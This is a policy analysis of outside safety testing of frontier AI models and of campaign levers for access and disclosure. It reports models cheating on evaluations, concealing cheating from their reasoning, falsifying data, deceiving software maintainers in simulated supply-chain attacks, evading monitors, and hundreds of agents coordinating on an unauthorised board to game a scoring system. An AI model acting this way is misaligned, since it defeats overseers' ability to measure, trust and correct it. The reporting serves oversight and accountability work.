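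The Hugging Face report came closest to testing whether a company would drop a nonprofit over a damaging finding. The Wall Street Journal says the report laid the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety, yet OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months later. But by then Altman had publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, and the fired researchers had warned people to watch for a break with METR, so dropping it would have looked terrible. A smaller nonprofit with a damaging finding about an unreleased model would have much less protection, particularly if nobody outside the company knew it was testing the model.

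## What did each kind of tester report about the same models?

Three of the most capable models of 2026 have public results from both UK AISI and at least one private tester: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. CAISI does not appear to have published anything on them, so all the government results here come from UK AISI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release and published the results within a week of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an exercise called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the exercise would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of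 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The institute then received a newer version of the model, which completed the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The difference from the earlier version's 3 of 10 could be due to chance, because a model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time would score exactly 3 out of 10 about one time in six, and exactly 6 out of 10 about as often. But the newer version also completed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it, so the improvement was probably real. The April report was soon out of date, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

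METR's figure for Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is a time horizon: the length of software task, measured by how long skilled people need, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calculates it by giving the model many tasks and fitting a curve in which the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the result doesn't measure how long the model can keep running. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, before the announcement, and added the figure to its public chart on 8 May. It said "at least" because it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

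The two results seem consistent, although UK AISI's score comes from a single hacking exercise and METR's is an estimate across many software tasks, most of which have nothing to do with hacking. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours should complete a 20-hour task a little less than half the time, and Mythos Preview succeeded 3 times in 10. Neither result shows that the model could break into a well-defended company. UK AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

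UK AISI also calculates its own time horizons for short, self-contained hacking tasks. It uses a stricter success rate of 80 per cent and limits how much text the model can process on each task. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, so the institute, like METR, had no tasks hard enough to measure it.

The testers agree more clearly about the trend. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 per cent success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using the same success rate, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. Both estimates depend on uncertain figures for how long the tasks take people, but the two organisations used different tasks, which makes it less likely that one faulty test produced the trend.

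### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a group of "trusted partners" on 26 June 2026, according to R&D World. METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release test the same day. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a version with safeguards turned off, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to questions from the Frontier Risk Report. The summary doesn't include the length of the test.

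METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Some of its submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to mark them. In another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
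|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same attempts can produce very different success rates, depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 30 hours. It solves two without cheating, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester excludes the six attempts that involved cheating, the model solved two of the remaining four, or 50 per cent.

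Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the range around 71 hours is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

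METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but because METR's main test had failed, it depended on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the summary. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the test as "robust formal oversight".

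UK AISI also reported cheating. In a study published on 21 July, it found that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the internet for solutions most often, according to The Decoder. METR and UK AISI used different tasks but reached the same basic finding about this model, so the finding is less likely to be a quirk of METR's software.

METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch worse behavior. UK AISI, however, found that models often did not mention cheating in their chains of thought and did not reliably admit it when asked. If this is common, monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning will miss some cheating.

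OpenAI's system card is the other main place to look for government findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer, the card lists findings from UK AISI but none from CAISI. That description may apply only to the card as it stood in July, because OpenAI issued an update on the GPT-5.6 models in August. Similarly, the main text of the system card for OpenAI's next flagship model has sections on tests by UK AISI and several private organisations, but none on tests by CAISI.

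### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model. The card summarises pre-release tests by UK AISI, the nonprofit SecureBio, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, among others. METR does not seem to have tested Astra before release, because the dated list of its model evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has no entry between GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

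UK AISI's most worrying result concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts harmful code into software that other people rely on. The institute gave Astra very difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the tools and websites, so Astra could not reach any real system. In some runs, it attacked outside software projects unrelated to its task. It also invented identities to deceive the people who ran those projects.

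OpenAI's card reports this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, the number fell to 2 of 500. UK AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 12 and 29.2 per cent rates must come from different runs or different ways of counting, so neither can be taken as a fixed property of the model.

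OpenAI's own tests comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol gave the opposite result. The company set up difficult hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI said that Astra was better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope.

Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI's test involved two targets inside the test system, while UK AISI's offered a route through the internet. Astra is also better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might complete more attacks even if it started no more of them. UK AISI warned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had worked out that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker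 evidence of what it would do in the real world. UK AISI was still studying this when the card came out.

Apollo's results were milder. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days, and it had fast access to a version with a readable chain of thought for only two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's runs included a statement that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

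SecureBio, the nonprofit in the group, had access to the pre-release model, a version with safeguards off, and two versions with safeguards. Astra achieved the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two tests of practical virology knowledge, but it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a third biology test and worse on a fourth. Astra's safeguards blocked 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought they should block, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also blocked slightly more harmless requests.

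#### Was Astra better behaved, or harder to catch?

In June, METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. Less than three months later, Astra showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also reported that Astra's chain of thought revealed less about what the model was doing.

UK AISI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Astra's time horizon for these problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute said Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It also gave the models rules about how to write their chains of thought. Astra followed them in 93 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 per cent. A model with these abilities could do more reasoning out of a monitor's view and have more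 control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

That doesn't show that Astra was hiding anything. UK AISI did not test whether Astra got past monitors, and it ran out of time for tests in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, but mostly when researchers had told it to try. METR had said that an ordinary pre-release test can't check whether a model has merely learned to avoid detection, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Neither UK AISI nor Apollo had that kind of access to Astra.

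### Why are the results so hard to compare?

The testers had different versions of the models, different amounts of time and different ways to publish:

| Model and tester | Timing and length of test | Access | Where the result appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, UK AISI | Before release, length not given | An early version, then a newer one | UK AISI's website |
| Mythos Preview, METR | March 2026, before the announcement | An early version | METR's public chart, 8 May |
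| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Before release, length not given | Final model, safeguards-off version and raw chain of thought | METR's website, with OpenAI's approval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI | Some results in the system card by July, length not given | Cyber filters off in its July tests | OpenAI's system card and UK AISI's website |
| GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI | Before release, in "limited" time | Raw chain of thought | OpenAI's system card, then UK AISI's website |
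| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo | Before release, three days | Near-final version, with visible chain of thought for two days | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio | Before release, four days according to NPR (the system card gives no length) | Pre-release, safeguards-off and safeguarded versions | OpenAI's system card |

UK AISI and Apollo ran different tests on Astra, so their findings don't show that a government tester is more willing to criticise. UK AISI reported simulated attacks on innocent people's software, but its test was about hacking and drew on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects. Apollo reported a large improvement, but it was looking for deception in a research task. Each might well have reached the other's conclusion if it had run the other's test. To learn whether independence made a difference, both would have to run the same test on the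 same version for the same length of time, and nobody has published such a comparison.

A developer's own tests can produce more alarming results than an outsider's, as they did with Astra. Irregular, an outside company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own staff, who had the most time and the best access, let Astra work on a widely used browser with up to 64 copies of itself helping. It broke into a version without some of the usual protections after 29 hours, and into the official version 12 hours later. OpenAI used results like these to conclude that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber risk.

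### Who investigated the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026, and METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. METR reported that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring system worked, not stealing the answers.

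No pre-release test of a single model could have produced that finding, because the trouble came from hundreds of agents working together inside OpenAI. METR and Redwood could study it because OpenAI let them into its offices and gave them records of what the agents had done. Because their review was limited, they could describe how the agents behaved in mid-July but could not determine whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or whether its fixes would work.

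Neither government institute has published an investigation of the incident. UK AISI's list of posts doesn't include one, although the institute did report on its own loss of control over agents that same month. CAISI was under instructions not to publish its assessments, so it may have investigated privately. With nothing public from CAISI, the US Senate relied on METR, a nonprofit, for an independent account of the incident. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on 30 September.

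On 28 July, METR had set out what an outside investigation of this kind should be able to answer, what access it might need and how investigators should share their findings. OpenAI's restrictions mattered for those reasons, since a tester who can examine only the week of an attack can't tell whether the same behaviour had been building up for months.

### Did any finding change what a developer did?

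The best evidence concerns safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described specific repairs they made after UK AISI or CAISI got past their safeguards. There is less evidence of this kind for nonprofits. METR's recommendations led OpenAI to change parts of its gpt-oss experiment, which improved the evidence about the model's risks but did not change a safeguard.

METR's more recent work could lead to similar repairs. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. One employee each from METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities there. A team at UK AISI does similar work on companies' internal monitors. Companies have an obvious reason to fix the vulnerabilities they learn about, but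 finding a vulnerability doesn't prove that the company fixed it.

Launches that an outside tester changed are much harder to find. UK AISI's results on Astra appeared in the system card on the day OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI added a new system to monitor Astra for misaligned behaviour while customers use it. The card says this system grew out of OpenAI's experience of using Astra internally, though it would also be a sensible response to what UK AISI found. UK AISI also reported that up to 80 per cent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning, which it had intended to use to monitor its own tests, were missing in long hacking simulations. The card doesn't say whether OpenAI fixed this problem.

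OpenAI paused some work on Astra before the launch until it met stricter security rules. The card attributes those rules to the Hugging Face incident and to OpenAI's own judgement that the model might be exceptionally good at hacking. The US government delayed GPT-5.6 and took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, but CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on either decision.

There is no documented case in which a finding by UK AISI, CAISI, METR, Apollo or SecureBio delayed or stopped the release of a model, so there is not yet an example to show that outside testing can stop a dangerous release. This is only limited evidence that testing has failed. A company that postponed a launch by two weeks after a bad result would not have to explain why, and its testers might be under contract not to. Testers can also be useful without delaying a release, if they find a flaw early enough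 for the company to fix it before the planned date.

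## What can campaigners get from each kind of tester?

Campaigners rarely need the technical details of a test. They need facts to put to a journalist, a member of parliament or a company's customers, such as who tested a model, when, and what the developer held back. Five questions measure how well a tester supplies such facts:

1. Can outsiders confirm that testing happened?
2. Does the tester publish its findings?
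3. Can the tester say what the developer refused to give it?
4. Can anyone compel answers?
5. Can the tester lose its access after an unwelcome finding?

Campaigners are unlikely to push for access that they think a tester already has, and in 2024 even specialists were mistaken about who had it. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, reported that many people in AI safety thought METR had continuing access to unreleased models. As far as the blog could tell from public information, METR had received no special access since it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023.

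The table shows the situation at the end of November 2026. "Yes" is a good answer to the first four questions and a bad answer to the last.

| Question | UK AISI | CAISI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders confirm testing? | Partly. It names some models, but ministers won't give a full list. | Barely. It gave a total in May without saying which unreleased models that covers. | Yes. Both sides announced the arrangement. | Yes. Both sides announced the project and its subjects. |
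| Does it publish findings? | Partly. It reports on the models it chooses. | No. Officials halted its reports in June, with one known exception. | Yes on paper. Anthropic has no veto, but the embedded team had published nothing by early November. | Not yet. It has promised two reports, which OpenAI can ask it to redact. |
| Can it say what it was refused? | Sometimes. Its director confirmed that it lacked Mythos 5.1, but its confidentiality terms are not public. | Unknown. Its agreements are not public. | Yes. It can describe limits on its access and dispute redactions. | Yes. It can explain limits and report refused attestations. |
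| Can anyone compel answers? | Partly. Committees can question it, and records law applies, with wide exemptions. | Partly. Congress can issue subpoenas, and a court can order the release of records. | Rarely. Records law doesn't cover it, though Congress could subpoena it. | Rarely. It is a private company outside records law. |
| Can it lose access? | Yes. Developers share models voluntarily. | Yes. Access is voluntary, and officials can also replace its director. | Yes. Anthropic chooses its evaluators. | Yes. OpenAI need not renew a four-month project. |

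The scores for METR and Apollo apply to one agreement each. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. So when a company announces that a respected nonprofit has tested its model, campaigners should ask to see the terms of the agreement.

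### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, highlights two commitments on outside testing in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Companies would assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They would also explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

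On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without publishing anything about safety tests. Two weeks later Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model. A spokesperson said only that it had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report would follow.

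Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said the report was missing because this was an "experimental" release, according to TIME. Days earlier, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April, 22 days after the release, but it did not mention outside testing. A longer version on 28 April referred to "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

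PauseAI called a protest for 30 June and expected more than 100 people, which would have made it the group's biggest. On 2 July a parliamentarian asked the government to assess whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and she welcomed a safety framework that Google had recently published (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She did not say whether Google had complied or whether UK AISI had tested the model.

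PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their own representatives and asked them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. News reports on 29 August counted 60 signatories, and the published version of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, from more than ten parties. They included members of both Houses and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter asked Google to do three things:

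- Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- Set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models.
- Say, for each release, which government agencies and other outsiders tested the model, and exactly when.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the statement, which said that Google's models undergo safety checks by UK AISI and others "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after 25 March, although most readers would take the statement to mean that the institute had tested it before release. Google also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

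#### Did Google break its promises?

PauseAI says that Google violated the spirit of the first commitment and explicitly violated the second. The second charge is stronger, because Google took almost five months to answer a direct question from journalists about government testing. Google could point out that the text PauseAI quotes sets no deadline. The commitments also let companies withhold commercially sensitive information, but it is hard to see what trade secret Google would have given away by saying that UK AISI had received the model, and when.

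The first commitment is looser because it only requires a company to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so the company can say that its own tests were enough. UK AISI's late access was therefore a serious gap in testing, but it did not clearly break the commitment.

#### What did UK AISI's silence cost?

UK AISI knew when it had received the model but doesn't appear to have told the public. For 157 days, campaigners could complain only that Google would not say who had tested it. If they had known the date, they could have made the much stronger complaint that Google had released the model to hundreds of millions of people before the government's testers had seen it. That would have been news in April, when the model was new, and would have given protesters in June and parliamentarians in July a specific fact to ask about. The August letter could not use this fact either, because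 Google disclosed it only in reply to that letter.

The institute may have had contractual reasons for saying nothing. It may also have thought that it would lose access to the next model if it criticised Google publicly. But a neutral list of models and dates would have been enough, and the institute could have published it without revealing any test results.

By January 2026, a parliamentary question stated as fact that Google had given UK AISI pre-release access to its next major model, Gemini 3. In December 2025, Google had also signed the memorandum that promised "priority technical access". The campaign may have helped, but nobody has shown that it did. Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models, so it may have returned to its usual practice.

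### Levers on government institutes

To get a written parliamentary question asked, campaigners need only find a sympathetic member. The reply goes on the public record within days or weeks, but ministers can avoid answering the question. In October 2025 Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, but in January 2026 he would not say which companies had given it access.

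Ministers seem more willing to give totals than names, so campaigners might get further with questions that ask for totals. For example, a member could ask how many of the models UK AISI tested in the past year it received before release, or how many developers refused a request for access. A member could also ask whether the institute needs a developer's consent to publish, which is a policy question that a minister can answer without revealing anything about any model. If a minister won't answer even that, campaigners can quote the refusal.

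Committees have more power because they can summon witnesses and keep asking questions. UK AISI's director discussed Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in a letter to a committee chair, which contained the kind of information about named models that Narayan had refused to give in January. Earlier press coverage of the Mythos story helped, because staying silent would have protected very little.

Another committee chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026 about the Hugging Face incident. In House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, how confident the government was in developers' pre-release tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She set a two-week deadline and said she would publish her letter and the reply. Campaigners can suggest questions to a committee's staff and then check whether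 the minister's reply answers each one.

In the United States, the equivalent tools are letters from members of Congress, hearings and subpoenas. The senators who wrote to the White House in 2026 mostly did not get what they asked for. Subpoenas should be harder to ignore, but the incoming Democratic chairs could not issue any until January 2027.

Records requests are slower, and the exemptions are broad. Even an unsuccessful request can help, because a lawsuit like Protect Democracy's may force the government to describe what it is withholding.

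### Levers on nonprofits and companies

Campaigners have the text of METR's promises and the company's, but nobody can put a parliamentary question to METR, and it has no legal duty to answer a letter. OpenAI published the terms of its November agreements, so critics could compare them with Sam Altman's pledge almost at once. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that OpenAI linked the project to the White House accord and did not mention that pledge. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired argued that the structure made it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted to. Outsiders cannot examine CAISI's agreements in this way because they do not have the text.

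Campaigners can also use published terms to work out what to look for later. Apollo has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". It may also suggest employees to interview, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. When Apollo's reports come out, campaigners can check them for the number of suggestions OpenAI accepted, and ask Apollo if it's missing.

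Disputed redactions are useful for a similar reason. METR told Reuters that its embedded team's report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of the work. If METR calls a redaction unjustified, campaigners can ask Anthropic about that specific passage, citing a source that has seen it. They will learn less if METR never objects, since it may have agreed with every redaction or wanted to avoid a quarrel.

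Nonprofit staff can also speak in public. METR's president and Apollo's chief executive gave evidence to the US Senate in 2026. But evaluators can't discuss confidential material, and they could lose their access if a campaigner presses them to. It is safer to ask about process, such as whether they had the time they requested, whether the company read the draft, and whether anyone asked for changes.

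Companies will sometimes answer direct questions that governments won't. For a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it intended to share its model with outside testers but preferred not to name them. OpenAI listed METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and both government institutes as testers of its o3 model, with the subjects each had covered. It said no outside evaluator had been given continuous access for more than three weeks, and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards.

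The companies supplied these answers themselves, and nobody verified them. Even so, the survey got a "no" from xAI months before the British government declined to tell Parliament whether xAI had given UK AISI its latest model. Sending every developer the same questions also makes a refusal easier to notice.

### Three demands and how they would have worked

The letter on Gemini asked Google to name its testers and give dates. It did not ask for a minimum testing period, or for a list of what Google had refused them. Campaigners who want more than names could make one of three demands:

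**Demand A:** "Give the UK AI Security Institute access to every major new model before you release it."

**Demand B:** "Give METR employee-level access, and let it publish its findings without your approval."

**Demand C:** "Give the UK AI Security Institute and a nonprofit you do not pay at least 20 business days with every major new model before you release it. On release day, publish who tested it, the dates, the kind of access, and everything you refused or removed, with reasons. Let each tester publish the same information."

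The events of autumn 2026 show what each demand would have caught.

| Event | Demand A | Demand B | Demand C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September: Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 | Not met | Not met. METR did not yet have employee-level access. | Not met, and Anthropic would have had to say so that day |
| 3 September: OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | Met, although UK AISI had limited time | Not met. METR lists no test of Astra. | Not met. SecureBio had four days and Apollo three. |
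| September: the White House asks for American tests first | At risk, for reasons outside the company's control | Unaffected | At risk, but the company would have to explain any delay |
| 15 October: METR's team at Anthropic | Unaffected | Met | Partly met. METR can describe refusals, but UK AISI has no matching guarantee. |
| 5 November: Anthropic redacts much of METR's evidence | Unaffected | Arguably met. METR published its conclusions. | Anthropic would have had to list and justify the redactions |
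| 16 November: OpenAI's four agreements | Unaffected | Not met, though OpenAI could say that it had let METR in | Partly met. Some assessors can report refusals. |

Demand A is short, and a journalist can check it with one question. Its main weakness is that it sets no standard for the quality of testing, so a developer could satisfy it by giving UK AISI an afternoon with the finished model. The demand also has to name the institute. If it required only testing by "a government body", Anthropic could have pointed to CAISI when it released Mythos 5.1, and outsiders could not have checked the claim because CAISI was not publishing.

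Demand B calls for much deeper access, but only if it includes the words "employee-level". Without them, OpenAI could have claimed to have met the demand on 16 November, when METR got access to records and checkpoints from a single training run. The demand also ties the campaign to one organisation, which has limited staff and may not want the job at every company. Even with the right to publish, the report may not contain much evidence.

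Demand C would have exposed more, but it is longer and easier for a company to accept only in part. A developer might also avoid formal refusals by settling the scope in private, so that the tester never asks for what it knows it won't get. Testers can counter this by publishing what they want before they negotiate. METR had published its proposal to OpenAI, so readers could see how far the November agreement between them fell short of it.

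The White House's request shows that a demand on companies is not enough. If a government tells a developer to keep a model from UK AISI, the developer can blame that government. British campaigners would also need to demand that their own ministers disclose any case in which another government has delayed the institute's access.

#### What counts as a release?

The Gemini letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once it is "publicly accessible". That would have closed the "experimental" loophole but left another for restricted releases. In 2026, Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to selected American organisations, so under the letter's definition it had not deployed the model. It would be better to treat a model as deployed once anyone outside the company, apart from its testers, can use any version of it.

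Even that misses models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise from internal use, long before release, for example if a misaligned model tampers with its successor. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, and a test of the finished model can't show whether the company monitors everything it should. A campaign concerned about incidents like the one at Hugging Face should therefore ask for checks before a company uses a powerful new model internally.

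Twenty business days may be too long for a minor update and too short for a big advance. Charnock and colleagues suggest that their lowest level of access might suit a small update or a low-risk model, while the middle level might suit a significant jump in abilities and the highest might suit a case where the decision to deploy depends on the result. They accept that deeper access takes up the company's staff time and could leak secrets, but think safeguards from other industries can probably deal with both problems. Campaigners could ask the company to state which level it gave and why, a request that is easier to defend than asking for the maximum every time.

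### What do current rules require?

The European Union goes furthest. Developers who sign its Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code defines as meeting best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" processes. The code doesn't name UK AISI, METR or any other evaluator, so developers can usually choose. Campaigners may therefore find it hard to challenge a developer that picks a weak evaluator or a low standard, but they can ask which of the three standards it claims to meet.

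The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal right of any body discussed here to examine a model, and the AI Act allows fines for providers that refuse it access. But the Act does not entitle the office to a copy of every model before launch. A European campaigner can ask whether the office has ever used its power to investigate.

**American states** have concentrated on who may check AI companies. In California, SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations and AB 1405 with a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help the public look up an auditor, but it doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hand over an unreleased model. In Illinois, SB 315 also deals with outside audits. For any such law, campaigners should check whether the auditor examines a model before release or only checks afterwards that the company followed its own safety plan. They should also check who chooses the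 auditor and whether the public sees the results.

**At the federal level**, Transformer points out that no one in the government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. Of the two main proposals in July 2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act would not create a right to access models, and the draft Great American AI Act would let developers ignore their licensed auditors.

Some lawmakers had also discussed moving CAISI to the energy, state or defence department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security expertise. But a move to a security department could make the centre's work even harder for campaigners to see.

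Under Executive Order 14409, developers choose whether to participate. There are no public criteria for selecting early-access partners, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some. Campaigners could adopt this modest demand, since it requires no company to reveal anything.

**The one-page White House accord** of September 2026 includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to Anthropic, the signatories promised to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could apparently keep that promise by hiring a commercial consultant to review a narrow subject and report confidentially. Campaigners can quote the accord to show that six companies have accepted outside review in principle, but they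 need a more detailed promise, such as Altman's, to show that a particular review falls short.

**In Britain**, access remains voluntary. TIME reports that Peter Kyle said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He became technology secretary that summer. In July 2025 Feryal Clark told Parliament that the government would bring forward AI legislation. Asked the same month about giving UK AISI statutory powers, she replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). More than a year later, UK AISI still could not compel a developer to give it a model.

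### Does asking for nonprofit access let governments off the hook?

Some critics think that campaigners should not ask for nonprofit access at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the legal standard of independence for accountants would bar many METR staff from auditing Anthropic. On this view, presenting METR as a substitute for a bank regulator is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

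A month after the article appeared, Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's findings, which improved METR's position. The article's central point still holds, because Anthropic can end the arrangement. A minister who doesn't want to regulate could say that respected experts are already inside the company, and a campaign that had asked for that would find it awkward to disagree.

But voluntary access for a government institute can also give ministers an excuse not to legislate, and in Britain it already has. In a House of Lords debate in July 2025, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer asked whether the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro strengthened the case for making safety tests a legal requirement. The minister replied that this was why the government had formed UK AISI, which was testing companies' models. He did not mention that Google had released the model before the institute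 received it. Campaigners who avoid nonprofits for fear of giving ministers an excuse would have to avoid UK AISI too, at least until it has legal powers.

Nonprofit access can produce the evidence that a law needs. Legislators could use findings such as METR's account of the Hugging Face incident to write specific duties. Private evaluators can also work within a legal regime, as they would under the Great American AI Act. The AI Office can already appoint outside experts, who then act backed by its authority as a regulator.

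This reply works only if campaigners keep asking for the law. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, responded to the Gemini case by telling TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and calling for real regulation. Campaigners can add one sentence to Demand C: "These terms apply until the law requires independent testing, and you will support such a law." If a company agrees to the access but rejects that sentence, campaigners can quote the refusal the next time a minister says that no law is needed.
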